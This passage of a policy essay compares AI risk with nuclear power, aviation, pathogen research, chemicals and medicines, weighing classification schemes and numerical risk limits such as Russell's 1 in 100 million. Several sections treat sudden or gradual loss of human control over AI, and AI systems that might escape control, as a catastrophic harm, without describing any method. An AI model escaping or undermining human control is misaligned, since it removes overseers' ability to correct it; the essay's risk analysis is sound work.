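A *discursive* strategy relies on discussion and public participation. It is meant to get governments and companies to take the distant danger of Cassandra risks seriously, and to build confidence in the case of Medusa risks, for example by setting up independent sources of information and giving affected people a part in licensing decisions. All three strategies can be useful for any class of risk, but which one Klinke and Renn prioritize depends on the class.

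Klinke and Renn place risks that are well understood, modest and reversible in the "normal area", where regulators can simply weigh risks against benefits. Every strategy for other risks aims to move them into that area, not to reduce them to zero.

A limit borrowed from another hazard is useful only if there is a probability to compare with it. Damocles risks have such a probability, but Cyclops, Pythia and Pandora risks do not. Someone who applies a reactor's limit to AI is therefore in effect treating AI as a Damocles risk.

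A risk can change class as people learn more about it or contain it. Klinke and Renn imagine a persistent chemical that begins in the Pandora class. If its users stop it from spreading everywhere, it moves to the Pythia class. It moves to the Cyclops class once researchers can estimate the damage, and to the Damocles class if they find that the damage is unlikely. Nuclear power arguably moved from Cyclops to Damocles as engineers got better estimates of how likely accidents were.

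### Seven dimensions for catastrophic AI risks

A more recent scheme covers only AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) rates six risks on seven dimensions. The risks are cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage, geopolitical conflict, and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The table gives the ratings for two of these risks.

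| Dimension | What it distinguishes | Weapons attack | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Deliberate or accidental harm | Deliberate | Accidental |
| Competency | Harm from a model's abilities or its failures | Abilities | Variable in the text, abilities in the summary |
| Entity | Humans or AI as the source | Humans | Variable |
| Polarity | One agent or several interacting | One | Several |
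| Linearity | A direct path to harm or feedback and cascades | Direct | Feedback and cascades |
| Reach | Harm to those involved or to third parties | Those involved | Those involved |
| Order | A direct effect or a consequence of one | Direct | Variable in the text, direct in the summary |

Chin built the scheme to match risks with safety measures. For example, a developer can guard against deliberate harm by checking who its customers are and tightening its security, while researchers can address harm from many AI systems interacting by mapping those interactions. Knowing that two risks have the same profile is useful for this purpose, even if one would kill far more people.

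The same feature makes the scheme unsuitable for choosing a risk limit. Chin assigns no probabilities or severities, and notes that AI-enabled surveillance by an authoritarian government has a profile similar to that of a weapons attack. Most of the dimensions also have little bearing on how much risk is acceptable. For example, a death caused by a chain of feedback is no more tolerable than one with a simple cause.

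Reach is an exception, because it concerns whether bystanders get hurt. But Chin rates a weapons attack as harming mainly those involved in the activity, even though an engineered pandemic would kill people with no connection to the attacker or the AI model. A regulator who relied on that rating would miss one of the main reasons for a strict limit.

### Three AI harms in the six classes

Suppose two careful raters try to place three AI harms in Klinke and Renn's classes. The first harm is a biological attack carried out with an AI model's help. Klinke and Renn put biological weapons in the Cyclops class, because the chance of an attack depends on human behaviour. One rater might put AI-assisted attacks there too, reasoning that AI mainly makes known methods easier. When Chin wrote in September 2025, there were no credible claims that AI models had suggested new routes to a biological weapon.

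The other rater, who would choose Pythia, could reply that the damage is also uncertain. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, while Lipsitch and Inglesby thought that a pandemic from a laboratory might kill from 2 million to 1.4 billion. Klinke and Renn do not specify in their class descriptions how wide such a range can be before the damage counts as unknown. AI tools that design biological molecules might also produce pathogens unlike any in the historical record.

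If the model were rated Cyclops, a regulator might let the developer sell it under close monitoring and strict liability while researchers estimated how much it helped attackers. If it were rated Pythia, the regulator would first restrict its biological abilities to approved laboratories and do the research afterwards. Cyclops seems the better class for a chatbot that explains how to grow a known pathogen, and Pythia for a tool that designs new ones, so "help with a biological attack" is probably too broad for a single rating.

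The gradual loss of human control is harder to classify. It would happen as people hand over decisions that they cannot later take back. A rater who thinks this is likely would put it in the Cassandra class, since the damage would be severe and would come long after the choices that caused it. The recommended response would be to build awareness and get governments and companies to accept long-term responsibility, for instance through codes of conduct.

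But Cassandra's class is for risks that experts already know are highly probable, and the evidence here is mostly argument and opinion. Chin's historical comparison is the Flash Crash of 2010, when interacting trading algorithms helped wipe out almost $1 trillion of share value. Prices rebounded within half an hour. The crash supports the claim that automation can build up for years and then fail suddenly, but not the claim that people couldn't recover.

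Pandora's class therefore fits better, because the harm could be widespread, lasting and irreversible while its probability remains unknown. The priority would then be substitutes, such as AI that answers questions without taking actions, and limits on which decisions people may hand over to AI. A rater who thinks the fear is groundless would choose Medusa. Medusa and Cassandra both call for a discursive strategy, but a campaign for Medusa would try to reassure the public, while one for Cassandra would try to alarm it.

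The third harm is a medical tool that sometimes recommends a dangerous dose. It hurts one patient at a time, and hospitals can count the errors, so it may belong in Klinke and Renn's normal area rather than in any of their six classes. They leave out small accidents that add up to many victims, such as car crashes, but Hohenemser and colleagues included constant harm from motor vehicles among their five marks of an extreme hazard. A tool that killed 1,000 patients a year, one by one, could therefore be a high priority under Hohenemser and colleagues' 1983 scheme and a routine matter under Klinke and Renn's.

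Another rater might point out that if many hospitals use the same underlying model, one faulty update could endanger patients in all of them at once. If such an update is unlikely but could do a lot of damage before anyone withdrew it, the tool starts to look like a small Damocles risk. The regulator would then limit how large an accident could be, perhaps by requiring the developer to try each update in a few hospitals first. If the tool were in the normal area, the regulator would only compare its errors with the lives it saves.

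### How the combining rule can decide the outcome

Raters who agree on every score can still disagree about which hazard is worst. Suppose a regulator has time to restrict only one of three AI systems, and everyone accepts the scores below. Scores run from 0 to 10, and higher is worse. The score for people harmed is the number of zeros in the number of people who might suffer serious harm, so 3 means 1,000 people and 6 means a million.

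| AI system | People harmed | Irreversibility | Uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring app for children | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Small model with published weights | 3 | 10 | 2 | 15 |
| Hacking model on its developer's servers | 8 | 2 | 4 | 14 |

Three rules for combining the scores each select a different system from the same table. A *weighted sum* multiplies each score by the importance of its criterion and adds the results. With equal weights, the tutoring app is worst. Under a *veto*, any score of 9 or more triggers restrictions, so the regulator would restrict the published model. If the regulator uses *ranked criteria* and puts people harmed first, the hacking model is worst.

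Weighted sums are flexible, but the result can depend on the weights. Doubling the weight on irreversibility gives totals of 24, 25 and 16, which makes the published model the worst. A regulator could double it by accident by adding a fourth criterion, how long the damage lasts. If each system scored the same on this as on irreversibility, the totals would again be 24, 25 and 16. Klinke and Renn include both criteria and acknowledge that some of their criteria are closely connected. Kusche (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and/as Risk*, describes a similar problem in a German proposal for rating uses of AI by how much harm they could do and how much the affected people depend on the system. The overlap between these two dimensions is acknowledged in the proposal.

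Adding scores also assumes that a point is worth the same on every scale. In the table, two more points for people harmed mean a hundred times as many victims. A two-point improvement in uncertainty cancels that out in the total, which few people would accept if they saw the actual numbers.

With a veto, a good score on one criterion cannot offset an extreme score on another. Klinke and Renn's classes work similarly, because one extreme feature can be enough to put a hazard in a class that needs special treatment. But the veto's result depends on its threshold. If the regulator lowers it from 9 to 8, the veto also applies to the hacking model, and at 6 it applies to all three systems and no longer helps the regulator choose. A hazard with two extreme features can fit two classes. Gradual loss of control, for example, fits both Pandora's and Cassandra's.

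Ranking the criteria avoids the need for weights, but a tiny difference on the top criterion then overrides all the others. If the number of people harmed came first, a hazard that harmed 101 million people for a week would rank above one that harmed 100 million for life. The regulator could treat scores within two points as ties. The hacking model and the tutoring app would then tie on people harmed, and the app would rank worst because its harm is harder to reverse. The width of a tie therefore matters as much as the order of the criteria.

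A regulator can use different rules for different hazards. Klinke and Renn recommend balancing risks against benefits in the normal area, but consider simple balancing inadequate where damage could be global and irreversible and knowledge is poor. This seems right for AI too. A hospital can weigh a medical tool's errors against the patients it helps, but good scores on delay and public alarm should not be enough to approve a model with a substantial chance of killing everyone. The regulator would still have to decide what counts as a substantial chance.

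### Whether schemes hide value judgements

Choosing weights and thresholds is partly a moral decision, but the result can look like a measurement. The sociologist Kusche argues that when experts turn values into numerical criteria, the decisions behind the numbers become invisible. The scheme may also treat people's principled objections to a technology as considerations to trade off against others. The discussion then moves from politics to expert committees, even though experts have no special authority on how much fairness is worth.

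For example, suppose people living near a new AI data centre object that nobody asked for their consent. Experts find that the health risk is tiny and put it in the Medusa class, and officials respond with leaflets about how safe the site is. The leaflets could be accurate and still not address the objection, which was about consent rather than the size of the risk. Klinke and Renn would also give the neighbours a part in the licensing procedure, but they write of combating Medusa risks with effective argument, research and communication.

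Klinke and Renn state that classification "is not a scientific task" and that people have to make value judgements when they choose the criteria, trade them off against one another, and decide how to cope with the remaining uncertainty. They want public values to inform all of these choices.

A scheme can also expose judgements that stay hidden when someone simply calls AI "the new nuclear power" without explaining which similarities matter. The two raters who disagreed about biological attacks could trace their dispute to whether a range from 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths counts as a known amount of damage. In the example with three AI systems, a critic can double a weight and see that the answer changes.

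This defence works only if officials publish the scores, the thresholds and the rule for combining the scores along with the result. It is weakest where the experts agree. Klinke and Renn think classification can be almost automatic if nobody disputes the data, and would normally leave it to scientific advisers or specialists in risk agencies. They would bring in political bodies and the public when the ratings are controversial. But experts who agree on every fact about a hazard can still share an unusual view of how much irreversibility or consent matters, and if no one outside the committee sees the weights, no one will challenge that view.

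## AI compared with nuclear power, aviation, pathogen research, chemicals and public health

The plainest combining rule is to rate two hazards on each feature and count the ratings they share. It treats every feature as equally important, which is a value judgement too, but anyone can check the count, or change a rating and count again. The table below rates AI and the five hazards that people most often compare it with. It uses these definitions:

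- Scale is the number of people that one accident or faulty product could plausibly kill. Low is under 1,000, medium is up to a million, high is more than a million, and extreme is everyone.
- Irreversibility is low if withdrawing the product stops the harm, medium if damage stays in one place for years, high if the harm spreads beyond recall, and extreme if humanity could never recover.
- Involuntary exposure is low if people choose the risk, medium if they can escape it only at a high cost, such as moving house, and high if they cannot escape it.
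- The split of benefits is low if the people at risk get most of the benefit, medium if they get a substantial share, and high if they get little.
- Unreliability of estimates is low if trials or accident records can check them, medium if careful estimates can differ by a factor of 10 to 100, and high if they can differ by a factor of 1,000 or more.

| Hazard | Scale | Irreversibility | Involuntary exposure | Split of benefits | Unreliable estimates |
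|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Aviation | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Pathogen research | High | High | High | High | High |
| Chemicals | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
| Medicines and vaccines | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| AI as a whole | Low to extreme | Low to extreme | Low to high | Low to high | Low to high |

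AI as a whole includes both spelling checkers and systems that might escape human control. Its ratings therefore cover the full range and overlap with those of every other hazard, so it cannot be matched to one in particular.

### Nuclear power

The worst reactor accident, at Chernobyl in 1986, killed about 30 people within months. A group of UN agencies and governments later estimated that the radiation might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the most exposed people. About 350,000 people had to leave their homes, and much of the surrounding land is still closed. People near a reactor can move away, though moving is expensive, and they use its electricity, as does the rest of their region. Analysts can check their risk estimates only roughly against the few cases of core damage.

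AI regulators could borrow nuclear power's licensing system more easily than its numerical risk limits. Nuclear operators need a licence to build, run or dismantle a plant. Behrens and Özcan add that French operators must also pass regular safety reviews, especially if they modify a plant. Regulators could similarly require AI developers to renew their approval whenever they retrain a model.

Nuclear risk limits vary too much between countries to provide a single standard. France limits the chance of reactor failure to 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, ten times stricter than the American limit. For large releases of radioactivity, *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* lists yearly limits from 1 in 100,000 in Japan to 1 in 10 million in France and Russia. An AI model has no core to damage, so even if countries agreed on a limit, a regulator would first have to decide which AI failure it applied to.

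### Aviation

The deadliest aviation accident, a collision between two jumbo jets on Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft, which stopped the deaths. Passengers choose to fly and get the benefit of the trip. Airlines operate so many flights that accident records give a good estimate of the risk.

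Aviation's one-in-a-billion limit on catastrophic failures transfers poorly to AI because it left out software faults, but the method of setting stricter limits for more severe failures is more useful. American guidance, as listed in *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, divides failures into four classes by severity. A minor failure, which might slightly increase the crew's workload, may happen between once in 1,000 and once in 100,000 flight-hours. A hazardous failure, which could kill a few people, may happen only between once in 10 million and once in a billion flight-hours. A regulator could likewise allow a hospital's AI tool to misspell a patient's name fairly often but to overlook an allergy only very rarely.

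The method depends on judging severity correctly. Boeing underestimated how dangerous it would be if the 737 MAX's flight-control software wrongly pushed the nose down, because it assumed that pilots would respond quickly. An AI developer could make the same mistake by assuming that doctors will notice when its system recommends a wrong dose.

### Pathogen research

In 1977 a flu strain that had disappeared in the 1950s came back almost genetically unchanged, probably from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. It killed an estimated 700,000 people, and its descendants circulated until 2009. A more dangerous virus could kill many millions, and people who had never heard of the research could not avoid it. The direct benefits of pathogen research go mainly to researchers. Two estimates of the chance of a pandemic starting in a laboratory differed by a factor of at least 3 million.

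In May 2025, a presidential order suspended US federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and called for new rules within months. Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines had passed by September without a new policy. The U.S. Government published its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) in July 2026.

The policy bans federal funding for experiments that meet two conditions. The experiment must aim at, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving one of seven results, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or resist vaccines. It must also be capable of seriously harming society, for example by causing a surge of patients that hospitals cannot handle. The ban extends to creating mirror organisms.

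A less clear-cut experiment, which might produce one of the seven results, can still get funding after a review:

1. The researcher and a committee at the researcher's institution write a full assessment of risks and benefits, and a plan to keep the work from becoming dangerous.
2. A single national body of independent experts reviews these documents, normally within 90 days, and advises the funding agency.
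3. If the agency funds the work, the institution's committee checks at least once a year that the researcher is following the plan.
4. If the work may have crossed the line into banned research, the researcher must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

The review body may also audit up to a quarter of the proposals that researchers declared harmless. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal life-sciences funding for up to five years.

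The policy contains no numerical risk limit. It classes an experiment as potentially dangerous if experts would expect a dangerous result with "a non-trivial likelihood", and it excludes results that are possible but highly unlikely. Reviewers could reasonably disagree about where that line falls. Marc Lipsitch, who has argued for stricter controls, said the policy could prove anything from too permissive to too restrictive, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology objected that stopping some of this research would leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

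Much of the system was unfinished in the second half of 2026. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) kept flagged projects on hold until it had issued its own requirements (*USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH, 2026). The policy gave agencies until mid-November to issue guidance. In August, NIH also proposed extending its laboratory safety rules from genetic engineering to all biological hazards (NIH, 2026).

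AI regulators could borrow the procedure of assessing an experiment before it starts, showing the assessment to outsiders with no stake in the work, and stopping if the danger proves greater than expected. They could not enforce it in the same way. In 2025 the United States had no general law on laboratory safety with enforceable penalties, and federal rules mostly did not cover privately funded research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The 2026 policy still works mainly by withholding federal money, which would hardly affect frontier AI because private investors pay for most of it.

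The pathogen policy also does little to control AI used in biology. It generally does not ban purely computational research, even if the software designs new pathogens, and applies only when somebody proposes to make such a pathogen. A White House group will monitor AI use in biology, but Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) points out that the policy does not call for banning AI from hazardous projects.

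### Chemicals and carcinogens

A gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed several thousand people in 1984, and the site was still contaminated decades later. Neighbours of such plants can move if they can afford to, while most of the products go to customers elsewhere. Regulators limit the risk of rare chemical disasters, for example through HSE's criterion for 50 deaths, and also limit small exposures to carcinogens over many years.

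EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1989), which dealt with benzene, established the American approach to airborne carcinogens. Two years earlier, a court had ruled that the agency must first decide what risk was acceptable based on health alone. It could consider cost only afterwards, when setting a standard with "an ample margin of safety".

The agency turned this into a range. It presumes that a lifetime cancer risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 is acceptable for the most exposed person, assumed to breathe the highest estimated concentration continuously for 70 years. It then tries to get as many people as possible below 1 in a million, taking cost and feasibility into account. For example, plants that made ethylbenzene and styrene posed a risk of 2 in 100,000 to the most exposed person and were expected to cause one cancer nationwide every 300 years. Further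 controls would have cost about $200,000 a year, or $60 million per cancer even if they had prevented every case, and the EPA did not require them.

This 1 in 10,000 is a lifetime risk, whereas Britain's limit of 1 in 10,000 for a nuclear plant's neighbours is per year. Spread over 70 years, the American range is roughly 1 in 700,000 to 1 in 70 million per year, so even its looser end is 70 times stricter than the British limit. The American figure also includes non-fatal cancers, and the EPA compares it with a deliberately high estimate of exposure.

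People who quote the range often simplify it. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* gives 1 in 10,000 as the limit for anyone within 50 km of a plant, but the EPA's 1989 decisions kept the risk for more than 99% of those people at or below about 1 in a million. The California Attorney General, commenting on a 2026 proposal, described any risk above 1 in 10,000 as legally unacceptable. But in 1989 the EPA called that figure a benchmark rather than a rigid line, and said it might reject a smaller risk if many people were exposed.

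Workers have much weaker protection than a plant's neighbours. The National Academies found that the US workplace regulator had not kept the lifetime risk from carcinogens below 1 in 1,000, largely because it thought stricter limits were technically infeasible. Limits revised in the 1980s left workers exposed to acrylonitrile, a chemical used to make plastics, with a risk of 39 in 1,000, or 390 times the presumptive limit for neighbours.

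Scientists have studied carcinogens for decades but still disagree about how potent some of them are. Ethylene oxide is a carcinogenic gas used to sterilise half of all American medical devices, or 20 billion a year (EPA, 2026). In March 2026 the EPA proposed withdrawing the risk-based standards it had set for sterilisation plants in 2024, partly on the grounds that it should not have relied on its own 2016 estimate of how strongly the gas causes cancer (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *Ethylene Oxide Quick Take*, 2026).

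The case also shows why the split of benefits is high for chemicals. The Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on EtO NESHAP Reconsideration* (2026), which opposes the change, counts 97 sterilising plants and 14 million Americans whom weaker rules would expose. These people are about 4% of the population, so they get about 4% of the benefit if they need medical devices as often as anyone else.

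AI regulators could borrow the EPA's practice of considering both the risk to the most exposed person and the total number of cases. This would suit an AI product that harmed people one at a time, because it might pose little risk to each user and still harm thousands. The EPA's lifetime risk figure of 1 in 10,000 would be too high for a catastrophe. If everyone alive faced that risk of dying in one, the expected number of deaths would be 800,000.

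### Medicines and vaccines

Thalidomide, which doctors prescribed for morning sickness around 1960, permanently injured about 10,000 babies. Governments prevented new injuries by withdrawing it. Patients usually choose their medicines and get most of the benefit. Clinical trials can measure common side effects but often miss rare ones, which appear only after doctors have treated many more people.

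Regulators judge a medicine by whether its benefits outweigh its risks for the people who will take it, and set no general limit on how dangerous it may be. A bone-marrow transplant may kill one leukaemia patient in ten, yet doctors offer it to patients whose disease is even more likely to kill them. Regulators are stricter about impurities because they don't benefit the patient. International guidance limits the lifetime cancer risk from impurities that damage DNA to 1 in 100,000, with an exception for drugs against advanced cancer. That limit is 10,000 times lower than the 10% risk a transplant patient may accept.

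Vaccines usually have to be safer than treatments because most people who receive them are healthy. In 1999 the first licensed vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea, left the American market because it gave about 1 in 10,000 infants a bowel obstruction. Rotavirus killed very few American children but about 1 in 300 children worldwide. If the vaccine had prevented half of those deaths, it would have saved about 17 children for every obstruction it caused. A risk that is too high in one country could therefore be well worth taking in another.

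AI regulators can therefore borrow a method and an institution from medicine, rather than a numerical risk limit. The method is to weigh benefits and risks separately for each group of patients. The institution is a regulator that requires manufacturers to run trials before selling a drug and approves each drug for particular uses. Both suit an AI tool that doctors use to treat patients, but not catastrophic risks such as a pandemic, because a trial can't confine those risks to volunteers.

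### How the match changes with the type of harm

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) covers eight categories of AI harm, from weapons to discrimination. The next table rates three harms, using a hospital tool that recommends drug doses as the example of a product that fails in use. The last column shows the hazard that shares the most ratings with each harm.

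| AI harm | Scale | Irreversibility | Involuntary exposure | Split of benefits | Unreliable estimates | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | High | High | High | Medium | High | Pathogen research (4 of 5) |
| Loss of control | Extreme | Extreme | High | Medium | High | Pathogen research (2 of 5) |
| Failure of a dosing tool | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Low | Medicines and vaccines (4 of 5) |

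An engineered virus would spread the same way whether it escaped from a laboratory or an attacker released it with an AI model's help. The main difference between AI and pathogen research is that more than a billion people use AI, so many of the people at risk also benefit from it. Risk estimates are poor in both cases. Touzet and colleagues point out that test scores measure what a model can do, while the risk also depends on who would attack and how. Raman and colleagues warn that estimates for new kinds of catastrophe may give a very broad range and no clear threshold.

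Pathogen research is a good comparison for AI-assisted biological weapons, but American policy on such research sets no risk limit. Anyone who wants a numerical limit has to take it from a less similar hazard.

None of the five hazards matches loss of control of AI well, because none of them could kill everyone. A particle collider would match it on four of the five ratings, and differ only in that most people benefit little from a collider. But counting matching ratings leaves out the strength of the evidence. Cosmic rays provide evidence that collider risk is tiny, even if the exact estimates are unreliable, and there is no such evidence for AI.

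The dosing tool resembles a medicine, except that patients may not know a hospital is using it or may find it hard to refuse. The hospital could remove this difference by asking for consent. A regulator could then approve the tool as it would a medicine, only for the kinds of patients who took part in its trials.

One general-purpose model could cause all three harms. A hospital might use it to calculate doses, a terrorist might ask it about viruses, and its developer might let it run experiments unsupervised. A regulator would need a separate comparison for each harm, and those comparisons would lead to different rules.

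### Dropping one feature at a time

The table shows which of the original five hazards best matches AI when each feature is left out in turn. A match that depended on a single feature would disappear without that feature.

| Feature left out | Biological weapons | Loss of control | Dosing tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Pathogen research | Pathogen research | Medicines and aviation tie |
| Irreversibility | Pathogen research | Pathogen research | Medicines |
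| Involuntary exposure | Pathogen research | Pathogen research and nuclear power tie | Medicines |
| Split of benefits | Pathogen research | Pathogen research | Medicines |
| Unreliable estimates | Pathogen research | Pathogen research and nuclear power tie | Medicines |

The match for biological weapons stays the same whichever factor is left out. The match for the dosing tool stays the same in four cases, but leaving out scale produces a tie. The match for loss of control, which was weak even with every factor included, stays the same in only three cases.

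This test is easy to pass because the five features tend to rise together. Pathogen research is high on all five, nuclear power is medium and aviation is low, so leaving out one feature removes little information. None of the hazards usually compared with AI is enormous but voluntary, or permanent but well understood. A hazard like that would make it easier to see which features matter.

### Which ratings are most open to dispute

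A critic could object that the ratings are only opinions, and someone who wanted a different match could sometimes get one by changing a rating or two. For example, if the dosing tool's scale were rated low instead of medium, its best match would be aviation. The scale is rated medium on the assumption that one faulty update could reach thousands of hospitals before anyone noticed. If pharmacists caught nearly all the errors, low would be more accurate.

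The scale of a biological attack is even more uncertain. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and closed one contaminated postal centre for more than two years, so a similar attack would rate low on scale and medium on irreversibility. Nuclear power and pathogen research would then tie, with two shared ratings each. The strong match with pathogen research holds only for attacks that use a contagious agent.

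The rating for the benefits of pathogen research is also disputed. Microbiologists who think this work protects everyone from outbreaks would change it to medium. Pathogen research would then match AI-assisted biological weapons on all five ratings, and it would still be the best match for loss of control no matter which feature was left out.

The most important disagreement is over whether to have a separate extreme category, and more data on accidents would not settle it. Without that category, loss of control would have the same ratings as help with biological weapons, and pathogen research would match loss of control on four features out of five. Someone who thinks the death of everyone is just a larger version of a terrible pandemic could reasonably merge the two categories, but someone who agrees with Parfit that extinction is far worse would keep them apart and conclude that none of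 the five hazards closely resembles loss of control.

The choice of hazards also affects the comparison. Behrens and Özcan looked for industries that could harm the public, sometimes across borders, and chose nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. If the first table left out pathogen research and chemicals, the closest match for AI-assisted biological weapons would be nuclear power, which shares only one rating with them. The tables also leave out some harms. Raman and colleagues count large-scale discrimination as a potentially intolerable risk, but it would rank low on a scale that measures only deaths, however many people lost jobs or homes.

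## How advocates choose precedents

People who fear that AI will kill everyone tend to compare it with nuclear reactors and airliners, while people who fear losing its benefits tend to compare it with the early internet. Either comparison can be reasonable, but few advocates start by listing the features AI shares with each hazard. Most already know which hazards have strict limits, so they can pick the one that gives the answer they want and look for similarities afterwards.

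### Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million

The best-known strict limit on AI risk comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. In an interview for *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (Whitworth, 2025), he compared AI with nuclear reactors. If the acceptable chance of a meltdown is 1 in 10 million per year, he said, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. In testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he compared AI with asteroids. He said AI should be no more dangerous than "asteroids and so on", and that people would accept something closer to 1 in 100 million per year.

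Official figures for meltdowns are much looser than Russell's. NRC (1997) gives the American objective for core damage as 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, 1,000 times his figure. The worldwide record, about one severe accident per 4,000 reactor-years, is 2,500 times his figure. Japanese utilities calculate the yearly risk of core damage at their operating reactors as between roughly 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. These are estimates rather than limits, and even the lowest is ten times Russell's figure.

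Koch reports in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* that Russell, at a conference in Munich, put the accepted risk of a meltdown at 1 in a million per year. That number appears in American nuclear policy, but for a large release of radioactivity rather than a meltdown. Behrens and Özcan treat it as a requirement, whereas NRC (1998) describes it as a guideline that the NRC had proposed for further study. In 1993, the agency's staff recommended that it stop trying to define a large release, because the guideline was stricter than the agency's safety goals.

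Russell's meltdown figure changed tenfold between the two occasions, but his limit for extinction stayed at 1 in 100 million. The reactor comparison therefore illustrates his limit more than it determines it. If he had started from the official meltdown figure of 1 in 10,000 and still required extinction to be 10 to 100 times rarer, his limit would have been between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million.

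That ratio is hard to defend, though, because extinction is far more than 100 times worse than a meltdown. A more careful version of the argument leads back to roughly Russell's number:

1. About 400 power reactors operate worldwide. If each just met the American objective, one would melt down every 25 years on average.
2. If every meltdown eventually killed 4,000 people, as Chernobyl may, reactors would kill 160 people a year.
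3. An extinction risk of 1 in 50 million per year also causes 160 expected deaths a year among 8 billion people.

Most meltdowns would kill far fewer people than Chernobyl, so basing the limit on a typical meltdown would make it stricter. Comparing AI with a single reactor instead of the whole industry would also make the limit stricter, at 1 in 20 billion.

The asteroid comparison has a similar problem. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that asteroids have a 1 in a million chance per century of causing an existential catastrophe, which matches Russell's 1 in 100 million per year. But Ord estimates the total natural risk at 1 in 10,000 per century, or 1 in a million per year. If "and so on" includes supervolcanoes and natural pandemics, the limit becomes 100 times looser.

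### Yearly limits and undated estimates

Koch reports Russell's claim that AI is "off by a factor of 10m". That factor is the 1 in 10 risk that some chief executives acknowledge, divided by Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million. However, the limit is per year, while the executives' estimates have no stated period. In the interview with Whitworth, Russell said that AI was 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. Those numbers fit a 10% risk spread over a century, or about 0.1% per year, divided by each end of his range for acceptable annual risk.

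Many estimates don't specify a time period. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the survey behind the 5% median, gave each participant one of three similar questions about extinction. Only one of the three specified a period, the next 100 years.

Some forecasters do say what period their estimates cover. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports two estimates of the risk by 2100: about 10% from Ord and about 3% from users of the forecasting site Metaculus. The table converts all three to yearly risks, assuming the risk is the same every year.

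| Estimate of extinction from AI | Period | Yearly risk | Multiple of Russell's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, over 10% | Ten years | Over 1 in 100 | Over 1 million |
| Ord, 10% | 2020 to 2100 | About 1 in 760 | 130,000 |
| Metaculus users, 3% | 2026 to 2100 | About 1 in 2,400 | 41,000 |

Correcting the units shrinks the gap a great deal, but even the lowest of these estimates is far above the limit. A sceptic would do better to dispute the estimates than the units. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists the AI researcher Yann LeCun at 0% and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky at almost 100%, and Russell testified that he couldn't say where the widely quoted figures came from.

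Russell said in Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026) that "safe" is fairly easy to define for an aircraft but difficult to define for AI. He told NDTV that governments should set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence. The limit for extinction would then not apply to a chatbot's bad advice.

### Refineries and airliners

*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* compares AI with oil refineries. Its author used to assess risks at ExxonMobil and wrote the essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which publishes such pieces as their authors' own views. Refinery engineers sort hazards on a grid by yearly probability and severity. According to the essay, the highest risk they routinely accept from one source is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a single death. The essay places AI on the same grid, using the 5–10%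 risk estimates from surveys of researchers, and concludes that a mature industry would have stopped work at once.

The essay compares the refinery figure with an American's yearly risk of dying in a car crash, but the refinery figure is the chance that one source of danger kills somebody, not one person's own chance of dying. A refinery with 500 such sources, each at the limit, would have about a 5% chance of a death in any given year. The essay leaves out this kind of addition for simplicity, according to a footnote.

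The essay also concedes that 5–10% is the total risk from a whole field, not the yearly risk from one project. Spread over a century, 5% is about 1 in 2,000 per year, only five times the refinery figure. Almost all the contrast therefore comes from the difference between one death and 8 billion, and the essay doesn't specify how much rarer the larger event should be. A risk-neutral limit, which falls in proportion to the number of deaths, would be 1 in 80 trillion per year, 800,000 times stricter than Russell's.

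To its credit, the essay includes a precedent that counts against its argument. NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on each mission, and about 1% of crewed launches have failed. The essay explains that everyone involved knows the risk and thinks the work is worth it, which is a relevant difference from AI.

The essay also acknowledges that its proposals would not meet its strictest standard, a limit of 3 in a million attributed to Arthur Compton. It estimates that an international ban on superintelligence would cut the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and that a huge investment in safety research would cut it by another factor of 10. Starting from a 5% risk, both measures together would leave at best a risk of 1 in 20,000, about 17 times Compton's limit. The precedents support the essay's alarm, but they don't give regulators a limit that its policies could meet.

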